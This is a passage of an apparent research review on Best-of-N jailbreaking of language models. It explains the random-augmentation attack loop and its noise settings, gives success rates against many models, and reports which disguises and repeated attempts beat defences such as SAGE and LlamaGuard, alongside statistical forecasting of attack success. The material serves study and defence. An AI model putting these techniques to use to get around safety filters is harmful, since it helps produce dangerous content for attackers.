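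After one version of this training, OLMo refused ordinary prompts with typos no more often than before, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by 6.4 points. The side effects were larger in other models. Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.5 points on a test of school mathematics after the same training, and all its fine-tuned versions refused more of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

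Li and colleagues had less success. Training on fragmented prompts stopped their attack on three of the five model families, but only because the models also refused harmless prompts more often. They trained a small set of added weights, whereas Wolf and colleagues updated the whole model and used its own earlier behaviour as the target, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, adding the missing kind of prompt to the training data is not enough.

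A defender can also screen prompts without changing the model. A perplexity filter may let a few typos through, since ordinary users make them too. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, instead had a language model assess each prompt several times for dangerous content and signs of a jailbreak attempt. They tested it on successful prompts from Best-of-N, which applies random augmentation over thousands of attempts. The evaluator blocked all of those from the original Best-of-N paper and 99.8% of those from their own replication. Llama 3 8B worked almost as well as Claude as the evaluator. These results fit the tokenisation explanation, because a model can evidently recognise a garbled request as harmful when asked to assess it instead of answer it.

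These prompts had been selected because they beat a model with no evaluator in front of it. An attacker facing the full system would keep trying until a prompt got past both the evaluator and the model, and 99.8% is less reassuring if that attacker can send thousands of prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states explicitly that its guardrail's mathematical guarantee does not cover an attacker who can keep trying. Its test does include repeated attempts, sending many garbled and disguised variants of 30 malicious prompts and counting a success as soon as the guardrail allows one.

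## Best-of-N: thousands of random variations

An attacker using Best-of-N jailbreaking can make far more attempts than the one in Vega and colleagues' study, who stops after 25 garbled copies of a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request and stopped at the first one that worked. They got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced.

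### How the attack works

The attacker runs a short loop:

1. Make random changes to the text of the original request.
2. Send the result to the target as a new prompt and collect one reply.
3. Have a judge decide whether the reply answers the harmful request.
4. Stop if it does. Otherwise go back to the original request and try again, up to a limit of N attempts.

The attack requires a text API, a judge and the ability to make a great many calls. It uses no token probabilities, gradients or surrogate model. In practice the judge has to be automatic, because 10,000 replies are too many for a person to read.

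Hughes and colleagues combined three changes. They scrambled the middle letters of words longer than three characters with probability 0.6, randomised the capitalisation of each character with the same probability, and shifted individual characters to a neighbour in the ASCII table with probability 0.06. They made the third change rarer because it quickly makes text unreadable to people. A harmless question treated this way might begin "exPaLIn hOw BRaeD rIsES". Vega and colleagues used much less noise in their main tests, altering about 5% of the characters.

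### Results on 2024 models

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, all asking directly for harmful content. The targets ran at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Because each false positive would end the search early, the team had the program ignore replies of 50 words or fewer, replies that mostly repeated the request, and replies in which the model tried to decode the garbled text instead of answering it. They then read every reply the judge flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive.

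| Target | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the attack's successes on the Claude and GPT models didn't need thousands of attempts, and making 100 attempts at every request cost only about $9 on GPT-4o. The success rate kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, roughly following a power law.

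The figures are probably a little low for some models. The search stopped once a reply was flagged, and if the human check then overturned the flag, the request counted as a failure, even though a later attempt might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues attribute an apparent plateau on Claude 3 Opus to this. On the other hand, they had switched off the Gemini API's optional safety filter, as an attacker would.

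Best-of-N also worked against two defended models. Circuit breaking, a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal processing once it starts to produce harmful content, limited the attack's success on Llama 3 8B to 52%. Cygnet, a commercial model from the security company Gray Swan, combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences. Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet at first, but the rate rose to 67% (one figure caption in the paper says 86%) when the team added a system prompt with examples in which the model copied the user's garbled style. About 90% of the replies that the judge flagged contained Cygnet's cut-off message, but it often appeared after the model had written something harmful. This version of the attack requires control of the system prompt, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have.

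The same loop also works on images and audio. For images, Hughes and colleagues displayed the request in random fonts, sizes and positions over coloured blocks. Up to 7,200 variations succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 87% for the same number of text variations. The image attack succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests to the other five models. For audio, they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sounds of a spoken request. This succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% of requests to GPT-4o's voice API.

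### Why variation beats resending

At temperature 1, some of these attempts would have succeeded without any typos. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times and compared the results with those from 500 random variations. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the variations succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for resending the unaltered request.

The paper gives conflicting success rates for the other two models in this comparison. The discussion gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the cost table gives 66% and 57%. The table must be closer to correct, because it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at only 63% after 1,000 attempts. The discussion probably swaps the two model names. If so, resending alone succeeded on about 19% of requests to GPT-4o and 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the random changes multiplied those rates by about 3.5 and 22.

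Resending works much better on weaker models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 replies from open models to each unchanged request at temperature 0.8. Its stricter judge found a harmful reply for 50% of the requests, while a simple keyword check found one for 100%, so a poor judge can easily make any repeated attack look perfect. A Best-of-N result on a small open model therefore means little unless the success rate for plain resending is reported with it.

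A variation that works once isn't a dependable jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times each, they got a harmful reply about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A success usually means the attacker found a variation with reasonable odds and then got lucky with the sampling.

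The team found no pattern in the variations that worked. They showed the models lists of successful and failed prompts, but the models couldn't describe what distinguished them. The request itself mattered much more. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although the exact number varied enormously. A provider therefore has no recurring string to block, but the attacker gets nothing as reusable as a CodeAttack template.

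If successful variations are this unreliable, an attacker might consider sending each one several times. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula for comparing the options. Let p_a be the chance that a single reply to variation a is harmful. With N variations of a request and M replies to each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [average over a of (1 − p_a)^M]^N.

Suppose one variation in ten has a 30% chance of success and the rest never work. An attacker with 100 calls would succeed 95% of the time by sending 100 different variations once each, and 64% of the time by sending ten variations ten times each. Sending one variation 100 times would succeed only 10% of the time, because the attacker would usually pick one that never works. For a fixed number of calls, trying new variations is never worse on average than repeating old ones. Biroli found that sampling several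 replies per variation can still reduce computation, but an API customer worried about rate limits has to consider the number of calls.

### Does a higher temperature help?

Two of the main studies of random augmentation seem to disagree about temperature. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their text attack at temperature 0, it did worse on every model, with drops ranging from 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Vega and colleagues report that random augmentation on top of sampling tends to reduce success, and suggest that providers could lower the risk by not offering greedy decoding.

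Hughes and colleagues measured the total success rate of varied prompts at each temperature, while Vega and colleagues measured the gain over unaltered prompts at the same temperature. That baseline changes with temperature. With greedy decoding it amounts to one attempt, but at temperature 1 the unaltered prompt produces 25 different replies, so repeating it is itself an attack. The gain can therefore shrink or turn negative while the total success rate rises.

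Adding the baseline back to Vega and colleagues' gains gives the totals for their character-deletion attack:

| Model | Unaltered, greedy | Unaltered, temperature 1 | Deletions, greedy | Deletions, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 26.0% | 29.8% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% |
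| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 87.3% | 61.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 98.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Deletions worked better at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding on six of the eight models and about equally well on the other two. This agrees with Hughes and colleagues and undercuts the advice about greedy decoding. A provider that fixes the temperature at 1, as Anthropic does for its newest models, gives this attacker the better setting.

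In the table, unaltered prompts also beat deletions at temperature 1 on five of the eight models, which seems inconsistent with Hughes and colleagues' results. This is partly because Vega and colleagues required only one of 25 replies to be marked compliant for an unaltered prompt, but two for a prompt with deletions, since human checks had found more false alarms on the garbled prompts. If one marked reply is enough for both, deletions win on five of the eight models instead of three. The true result is probably somewhere in between.

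The studies also differ in other ways, and no experiment has tested the effect of each difference separately. Hughes and colleagues used closed models, heavier noise, 500 attempts and more plainly harmful requests. Resending a prompt works well when the model already has a fair chance of answering, as with many of SORRY-Bench's borderline topics, but the attacker has more to gain from changing the prompt when that chance is close to zero.

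Biroli's model combines the two kinds of randomness in one expression. The chance that a variation succeeds is exp(−α − η/T), capped at 1, where α is a barrier set by the request, η is an extra barrier that depends on the variation, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature lowers the second barrier but not the first. Biroli fitted the formula to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used it to predict success at other temperatures. The formula can't hold all the way down to greedy decoding, because it predicts almost no successes as T approaches zero, whereas Hughes and colleagues' attack still worked at temperature 0.

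### Character noise or a change of form?

Random typos are an easy way to vary a prompt, but other changes may succeed more often with the same number of calls. Hughes and colleagues found early evidence of this when they preceded the real request with a long series of invented exchanges in which the model complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Best-of-N alone took 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate, and adding the prefix reduced that to 218.

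*Depth, Not Breadth*, from July 2026, compares character noise with a code disguise based on CodeAttack, using 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on open models. On Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, the two attacks succeeded on a similar number of requests, 89 with noise and 95 with the disguise. But about half of individual attempts with the disguise succeeded, compared with 11% of those with noise, so the disguise is clearly the better choice for an attacker limited to a few calls.

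The noise changes on every attempt, while the code disguise produces the same prompt each time and relies on the target's sampling to vary the response. The paper therefore adds further combinations on Llama 3.1 8B. It also tests each against two defences: SAGE, which instructs the target to assess the request before answering, and LlamaGuard 3, a separate classifier that screens the prompt.

| What the attacker sends | New prompt each time? | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard 3 |
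|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character noise | Yes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | Yes | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Code disguise | No | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Paraphrases in the code disguise | Yes | 99 | 74 | 57 |

(The numbers are requests answered, out of 100.)

Against SAGE, nearly all of the gain came from putting the plain request into code, which raised the count from 7 to 67. Varying the wording inside the code added 7 more, which could be chance. Against LlamaGuard 3, varying the wording helped, while putting the request into code made little difference. Character noise also gives the classifier a new prompt every time, but it got only 16 answers, compared with 52 for paraphrases, so variety seems to help only if it changes something the classifier responds to. WildGuard, a different classifier, let more requests through with character noise than with paraphrases.

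Character noise therefore works fairly well against an undefended model but poorly against either of these defences. It does survive simple cleaning. The team built a filter that standardised characters, converted capitals to lower case and collapsed spaces, but all 100 variations of a typical request still differed from one another afterwards, because the filter undoes the random capitals but not the scrambled letters.

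Only 24 of the 67 successes against SAGE produced a reply with specifics useful in practice, and two later runs with a corrected code template produced slightly fewer successes, 61 and 59. The models were all open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The disguise worked less well against SAGE on the other models, with 22 successes on Qwen 2.5 7B and 15 on Gemma 2 9B.

SAGE is particularly weak against repeated attempts because the target writes its safety assessment and its answer in a single reply, so each attempt samples the assessment again. At temperature 0, successes against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 59 to 16, while successes against the undefended model fell only from 96 to 83. Successes against SelfDefend, a defence that runs its check on a separate model at temperature 0, fell from 21 to 13. A provider can avoid much of this weakness by keeping the safety check separate and deterministic,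 although the paper doesn't measure the extra computing or wrongful refusals this might cause.

### Attempts that aren't really different

*Depth, Not Breadth* also describes a mistake in its first experiments that others could easily make. The code disguise always turned the same request into the same prompt, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The hundred "attempts" were therefore one attempt repeated, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed them. Every stored reply came from the model and looked normal, so reading the replies didn't reveal the problem. The team switched to temperature 1 and reran everything.

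As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In the new runs, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio doesn't always mean an error, because a classifier that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal message each time. But without some variation in the prompt, the target or the defence, a success rate "after 100 attempts" is only the result of one attempt repeated 100 times.

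### Reasoning models and current frontier models

Reasoning before answering gave models some protection, but not much. The abstract of the version that Hughes and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 adds OpenAI's o1 to the list of models that Best-of-N can jailbreak. In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported a success rate of 69.2% against o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% against GPT-4o mini. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) used the method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, with a wider set of changes that included spacing and character substitution.

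Direct evidence on the newest closed models is scarce. The nearest substitute is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested fixed transformations on Anthropic's 2026 models. Franco put 7,826 harmful requests through six automatic transformations, including ciphers, Base64 encoding and splitting the request into pieces. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The transformations succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. TAP, which uses feedback, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1. One-off persuasive rewording, which uses no feedback, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% to Fable 5.

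These results suggest that changing the surface of a request is now far less effective than changing how it is phrased, at least on Anthropic's models. But Franco made only six disguised attempts per request, and Best-of-N relies on thousands. If every attempt on Fable 5 had the same independent chance of success, the observed rate would mean that about 4% of requests were jailbroken within 100 attempts and 97% within 10,000. The 97% figure is surely far too high, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others, and the 17 successes behind the estimate may have come from a few easy ones.

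## How success grows with the number of attempts

Extrapolating Franco's result for Claude Fable 5 to 10,000 attempts gave an implausible 97% success rate, because the calculation treated every request as equally hard. Requests vary widely in difficulty, and a realistic forecast has to account for how they vary, because that determines how much an attacker gains from more attempts.

### From one attempt to many

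Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. ASR@N is the average of this over the K requests in a test, each with its own p:

ASR@N = [(1 − (1 − p₁)^N) + … + (1 − (1 − p_K)^N)] / K.

Take a test in which half the requests have a p of 0.1 and the other half a p of 0.001.

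| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | ASR@N | ASR@N if every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 93% | 2.5% | 48% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The last column repeats the mistake in the Fable 5 estimate. It uses the right average chance of success, 5.05%, but predicts 99% after 100 attempts when the true figure is 55%.

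After 100 attempts, practically every request that remains unbroken is a hard one, whether the easy requests had a p of 0.1 or 0.5. In general, the requests that remain unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with a p of about 1/N or less, so ASR@10,000 depends on how many requests have a p below 1/10,000. A short test gives little information about those requests. Even a request with a p of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, and would then look the same as a request that can never succeed.

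### The power law

Hughes and colleagues did not estimate p for each request. They fitted a curve to the overall success rate of Best-of-N:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, 10^(−b). On GPT-4o, for example, the success rate rose from 49% after 100 attempts to 74% after 1,000, which multiplied −log(ASR) by 0.42, from 0.71 to 0.30. Applying the same factor again predicts 88% after 10,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 89%.

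To test such forecasts, the team fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently underestimated high ones. The curve describes the data but does not explain why they follow a power law or what determines b.

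### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an explanation. Their method, SABER, assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under this distribution, the share of requests with a p below some small value x is roughly proportional to x^α. Since the requests that survive N attempts are roughly those with a p below 1/N, the unbroken share should shrink in proportion to N^(−α). Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution confirms this for large N:

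1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues found, with b equal to α.

An attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests. That is twice as many when α is 1 and 76 times as many when α is 0.16. One passage in the paper wrongly associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, which contradicts both the formula and the results.

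SABER works in three steps:

1. Send each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it: ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into the formula for ASR@N, treats any request with no successes so far as unbreakable. In the worked example, its prediction from 100 attempts would be a success rate of about 55% after 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 82%.

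Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the real success rates, then gave each method only 100 of them. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1,000 were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its results table supports 1.66.)

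The table shows results on GPT-4.1 mini, a small closed model from 2025, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to write jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | Fitted α | Simple forecast | SABER forecast | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random character noise | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
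| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

On a single attempt, ADV-LLM succeeds about 27% of the time, going by the fitted distribution, against 15% for character noise. But character noise overtakes it by 15 attempts and is 17 percentage points ahead after 1,000. This happens because ADV-LLM's suffixes break some requests easily and others almost never. In the fitted distributions, about 26% of requests have a p below 0.001 for ADV-LLM, compared with about 11% for character noise. He and colleagues found a similar reversal between TAP and Best-of-N, so a ranking of attacks means little without the number of attempts.

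SABER can also help a tester allocate a limited number of calls. In simulations with 10,000 calls in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests, which favors covering many requests over trying each one many times.

The Beta assumption is convenient but doesn't always hold. It passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The clearest failures had too many requests that succeeded almost never or almost always. A Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if repeated enough. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some requests never succeed and ASR levels off below 100%, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a p of zero from a p of 0.0001. Feng and colleagues didn't test frontier models because of the cost.

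### Does the exponent stay constant?

Biroli argues that the power law is only an approximation, and that its exponent rises as the attacker makes more attempts. The argument uses a "trap model" borrowed from the physics of glass, whose barrier formula Biroli also used to predict the effect of temperature. Five numbers describe a language model under a given attack: the average and spread of the requests' baseline barriers, the average and spread of their susceptibility to random variations, and the correlation between the two.

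With one reply per variation, these numbers combine into a single barrier for each request, and the barriers follow a bell curve. Since p falls exponentially as the barrier rises, the logarithm of p also follows a bell curve, so p has a log-normal distribution.

The two distributions differ mainly in how many very hard requests they predict. Under a Beta distribution, each tenfold drop in p reduces the share of requests below that value by the same factor. Under a log-normal distribution, each further drop reduces the share by a larger factor than the last, so extremely hard requests are rarer. On a log-log plot against the number of attempts, the share of requests still unbroken then curves downward, whereas a power law would be a straight line.

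Biroli tested this with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. On the 7B model, the exponent kept rising under both judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier.

| Attempts | Exponent, Granite judge | Exponent, HarmBench judge | Biroli's prediction for the HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
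| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Doubling the attempts breaks about 9% of the remaining requests at an exponent of 0.13 and about 36% at 0.65. Biroli also fitted both the log-normal and Beta distributions to results from up to 100 attempts per request and extrapolated them to 10,000. With the HarmBench judge, the log-normal forecast of the share of requests left unbroken on the 7B model was typically off by a factor of 1.07, and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.72.

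The errors in the earlier studies are consistent with a rising exponent. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1,000 were too low in 9 of 12 cases, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Still, SABER's errors were small, because Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 10, whereas Biroli extrapolated by a factor of 100. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the two distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

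Biroli's evidence also comes from conditions that differ from an attack on a closed model. The long runs added noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), which requires access to the weights. A check with typo-like character noise supported the same general statistical model, but covered one open model and only 100 variations of each request. Biroli also seems to have compared the log-normal with the plain fitted Beta, without SABER's third step, which starts from the measured ASR@n.

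In the trap model, success depends on how much difficulty varies between requests as well as on the average. If two language models have the same average barrier, the one with the wider spread takes fewer attempts to jailbreak on its easiest requests but more on its hardest. It would therefore look less robust in a test with few attempts and more robust in a test with thousands.

### When a few requests dominate the curve

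Biroli also disputes a finding by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) that the power law eventually changes to exponential growth in success, and attributes the change to the limited number of requests in a test. Any finite list contains a hardest request. Once all the others have broken, the remaining failure rate is (1 − p)^N for that request, divided by the number of requests, which falls exponentially whatever the distribution of p. The worked example behaves this way after about 100 attempts, since only requests with a p of 0.001 remain.

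To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which took more attempts in larger subsets. This pattern fits a limit of the dataset better than a change in the model's behavior.

Deciding between the Beta and the log-normal would take many attempts on many requests, because their forecasts diverge slowly. If 50% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 25% after 1,000, the Beta's power law predicts 12.5% after 10,000 and 6% after 100,000. A log-normal that matches the first two figures predicts roughly 9% and 2%. With 159 requests, the gap at 10,000 attempts is about five requests, which chance or a few wrong verdicts could easily produce. A convincing test on a closed model would need thousands of requests, ordinary text changes and a judge with almost no false positives.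 If the unbroken share stopped falling altogether, neither distribution would be right.

### Judge errors accumulate

Judge errors affect every attempt, so the measured ASR@N replaces p with the chance that the judge marks an attempt as a success. A judge that misses half of the successes only makes the attack appear to need about twice as many attempts. False positives are worse because they keep that chance above zero even for a request that never succeeds. A judge that wrongly flags one failure in 1,000 gives such a request a 63% chance of counting as broken within 1,000 attempts, the same figure as for the hard half of the worked example, where the successes were real.

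Biroli checked 500 replies from Qwen 2.5 3B by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting for how common each kind of reply was, 14% of the replies flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% of those flagged by both. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 replies flagged by Granite alone were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to these requests. At that rate, a request that never draws a harmful reply has a 76% chance of being counted as broken within 100 attempts.

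Granite scored all 400 requests as broken within 10,000 attempts. When both judges had to agree, the same replies left 39 requests unbroken. Granite's early crossover to exponential growth on this model, at roughly 100 attempts, therefore reflects Granite's scoring more than the model's safeguards.

The same caution applies to SABER, which forecasts the success rate under a given judge. Feng and colleagues' "ground truth" consists of automated verdicts, and for character noise on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1,000 was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading every reply that their judge flagged. Manual review is practical when the search for each request stops at the first flag, but not when researchers need to count every success in millions of replies.

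### One success or reliable success

ASR@N is a suitable measure when an attacker needs only one good answer, such as a single set of instructions. Someone who sells jailbreak prompts, or builds an automated service on a jailbroken model, needs a prompt that works nearly every time. The relevant measure for that attacker is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is the average of p^k.

For the same prompt, the chance that at least one call succeeds can be far higher than the chance that every call does. Hughes and colleagues' successful text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time at temperature 1. At that rate, ten calls have a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer and about a 0.0006% chance of producing ten harmful answers. Even a prompt that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. At temperature 0, prompts tended to either work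 or fail consistently, so an attacker who could set the temperature could pick out the reliable ones.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) studies this distinction. It tests Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

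That drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, and they attribute it entirely to the judge giving inconsistent verdicts, so it isn't evidence that the prompts are unreliable. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 cut Crescendo's success rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%. Researchers can easily avoid this problem by running the judge at temperature 0, although it can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

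In a second experiment, closer to what an attacker would do, Monteuuis and colleagues accepted a prompt during the search only if it passed ten times in a row. This raised the success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. An attacker can therefore use extra calls to find more reliable prompts. The size of these gains is uncertain, because the researchers mention a ten-prompt test set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another.

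### A benchmark with a single prompt

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, does not measure the effect of repeated attempts, because its attacker gets only one response to one prompt. To compare models on equal terms, Maple and colleagues send each harmful request to a model twice, once as written and once inside a known jailbreak. The increase in unsafe responses with the jailbreak is the model's "resilience gap".

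The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 harm categories. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. They then favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers chose those that were clearest and easiest to disguise. The results cover 11 attacks, which remain secret so that developers can't train against them. An automated evaluator scores each response on whether it treats the harm as acceptable and whether it gives usable help.

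The average gap across the eight open-weight models was 7.57 points, but three smaller models averaged about 21 points, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These three models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the evaluator may have misclassified their replies, but the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

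| What the test varied | Unsafe responses, plain request | Unsafe responses, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Role-play and templates, all categories | 11.1% | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, all categories | 11.1% | 32.8% |

The attacks did the most damage in the categories where models had refused most reliably. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and small changes to the text produced unsafe responses only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. These rates compare single attempts fairly, but they could mislead a provider about random typos, which rely on repeated attempts.

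Compared with human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate in the main test, every model would score at least 37.9% unsafe, even one that never gave a harmful answer. The measured average under attack was 18.65%, so the human-labelled responses must have been harder to judge than the rest, and a provider can't use these error rates to correct the results. The labels are also uncertain, because nine people labelled the first 40 responses but only one person labelled the remaining 819.

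A provider can use the benchmark to check whether a new model resists familiar jailbreaks better than the previous one, and to find categories of harm where its refusals are fragile. The provider can't tell from the score how the model would fare against a persistent attacker. An 18.65% success rate could mean that the same 18.65% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so repeating them would gain nothing. If every prompt instead had an 18.65% chance on each try, 25 tries would succeed on more than 99% of prompts.

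Maple and colleagues have also postponed testing closed API models until later versions, partly because some providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing. A provider with its own copy of a closed model doesn't face that obstacle. It could send each attack prompt about ten times and use SABER to estimate how the success rate would grow with more attempts, but it would need a far more accurate evaluator.

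## Comparing attacks by what they cost

Counting attempts is not a fair way to compare attacks, because an attempt takes far more computing in some attacks than in others. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one step of GCG's gradient search takes roughly 50 times as much computing as one try with a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore compared GCG, PAIR and a template attack by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) each used, testing them on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

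### The cost of one step

A language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs to process L tokens.

The template attack picks at random from eight disguises, such as a persona or Base64 encoding, and wraps the request in one of them. If a 7B target writes a reply of 250 tokens, the attempt takes

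2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs.

PAIR also needs compute for the attacker model that rewrites the prompt. A 7B attacker uses 1.4 TFLOPs for every 100 tokens it reads or writes.

GCG scores 128 candidate suffixes at each step in this study, and Ehghaghi and colleagues charge the gradient calculation as three more passes through the model. If the request and suffix come to 100 tokens, the search takes

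131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 183 TFLOPs,

and generating the reply brings the step to 187. None of these figures includes the judge, which reads one reply per step in all three attacks.

The formulas count the compute the target uses to generate its reply, but not the compute it uses to process a template. A 300-token template would add 4.2 TFLOPs and more than double the compute for the attempt. That is negligible compared with the compute GCG uses, but it would matter for an attack that fills the prompt with a hundred invented exchanges.

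### The risk-compute curve

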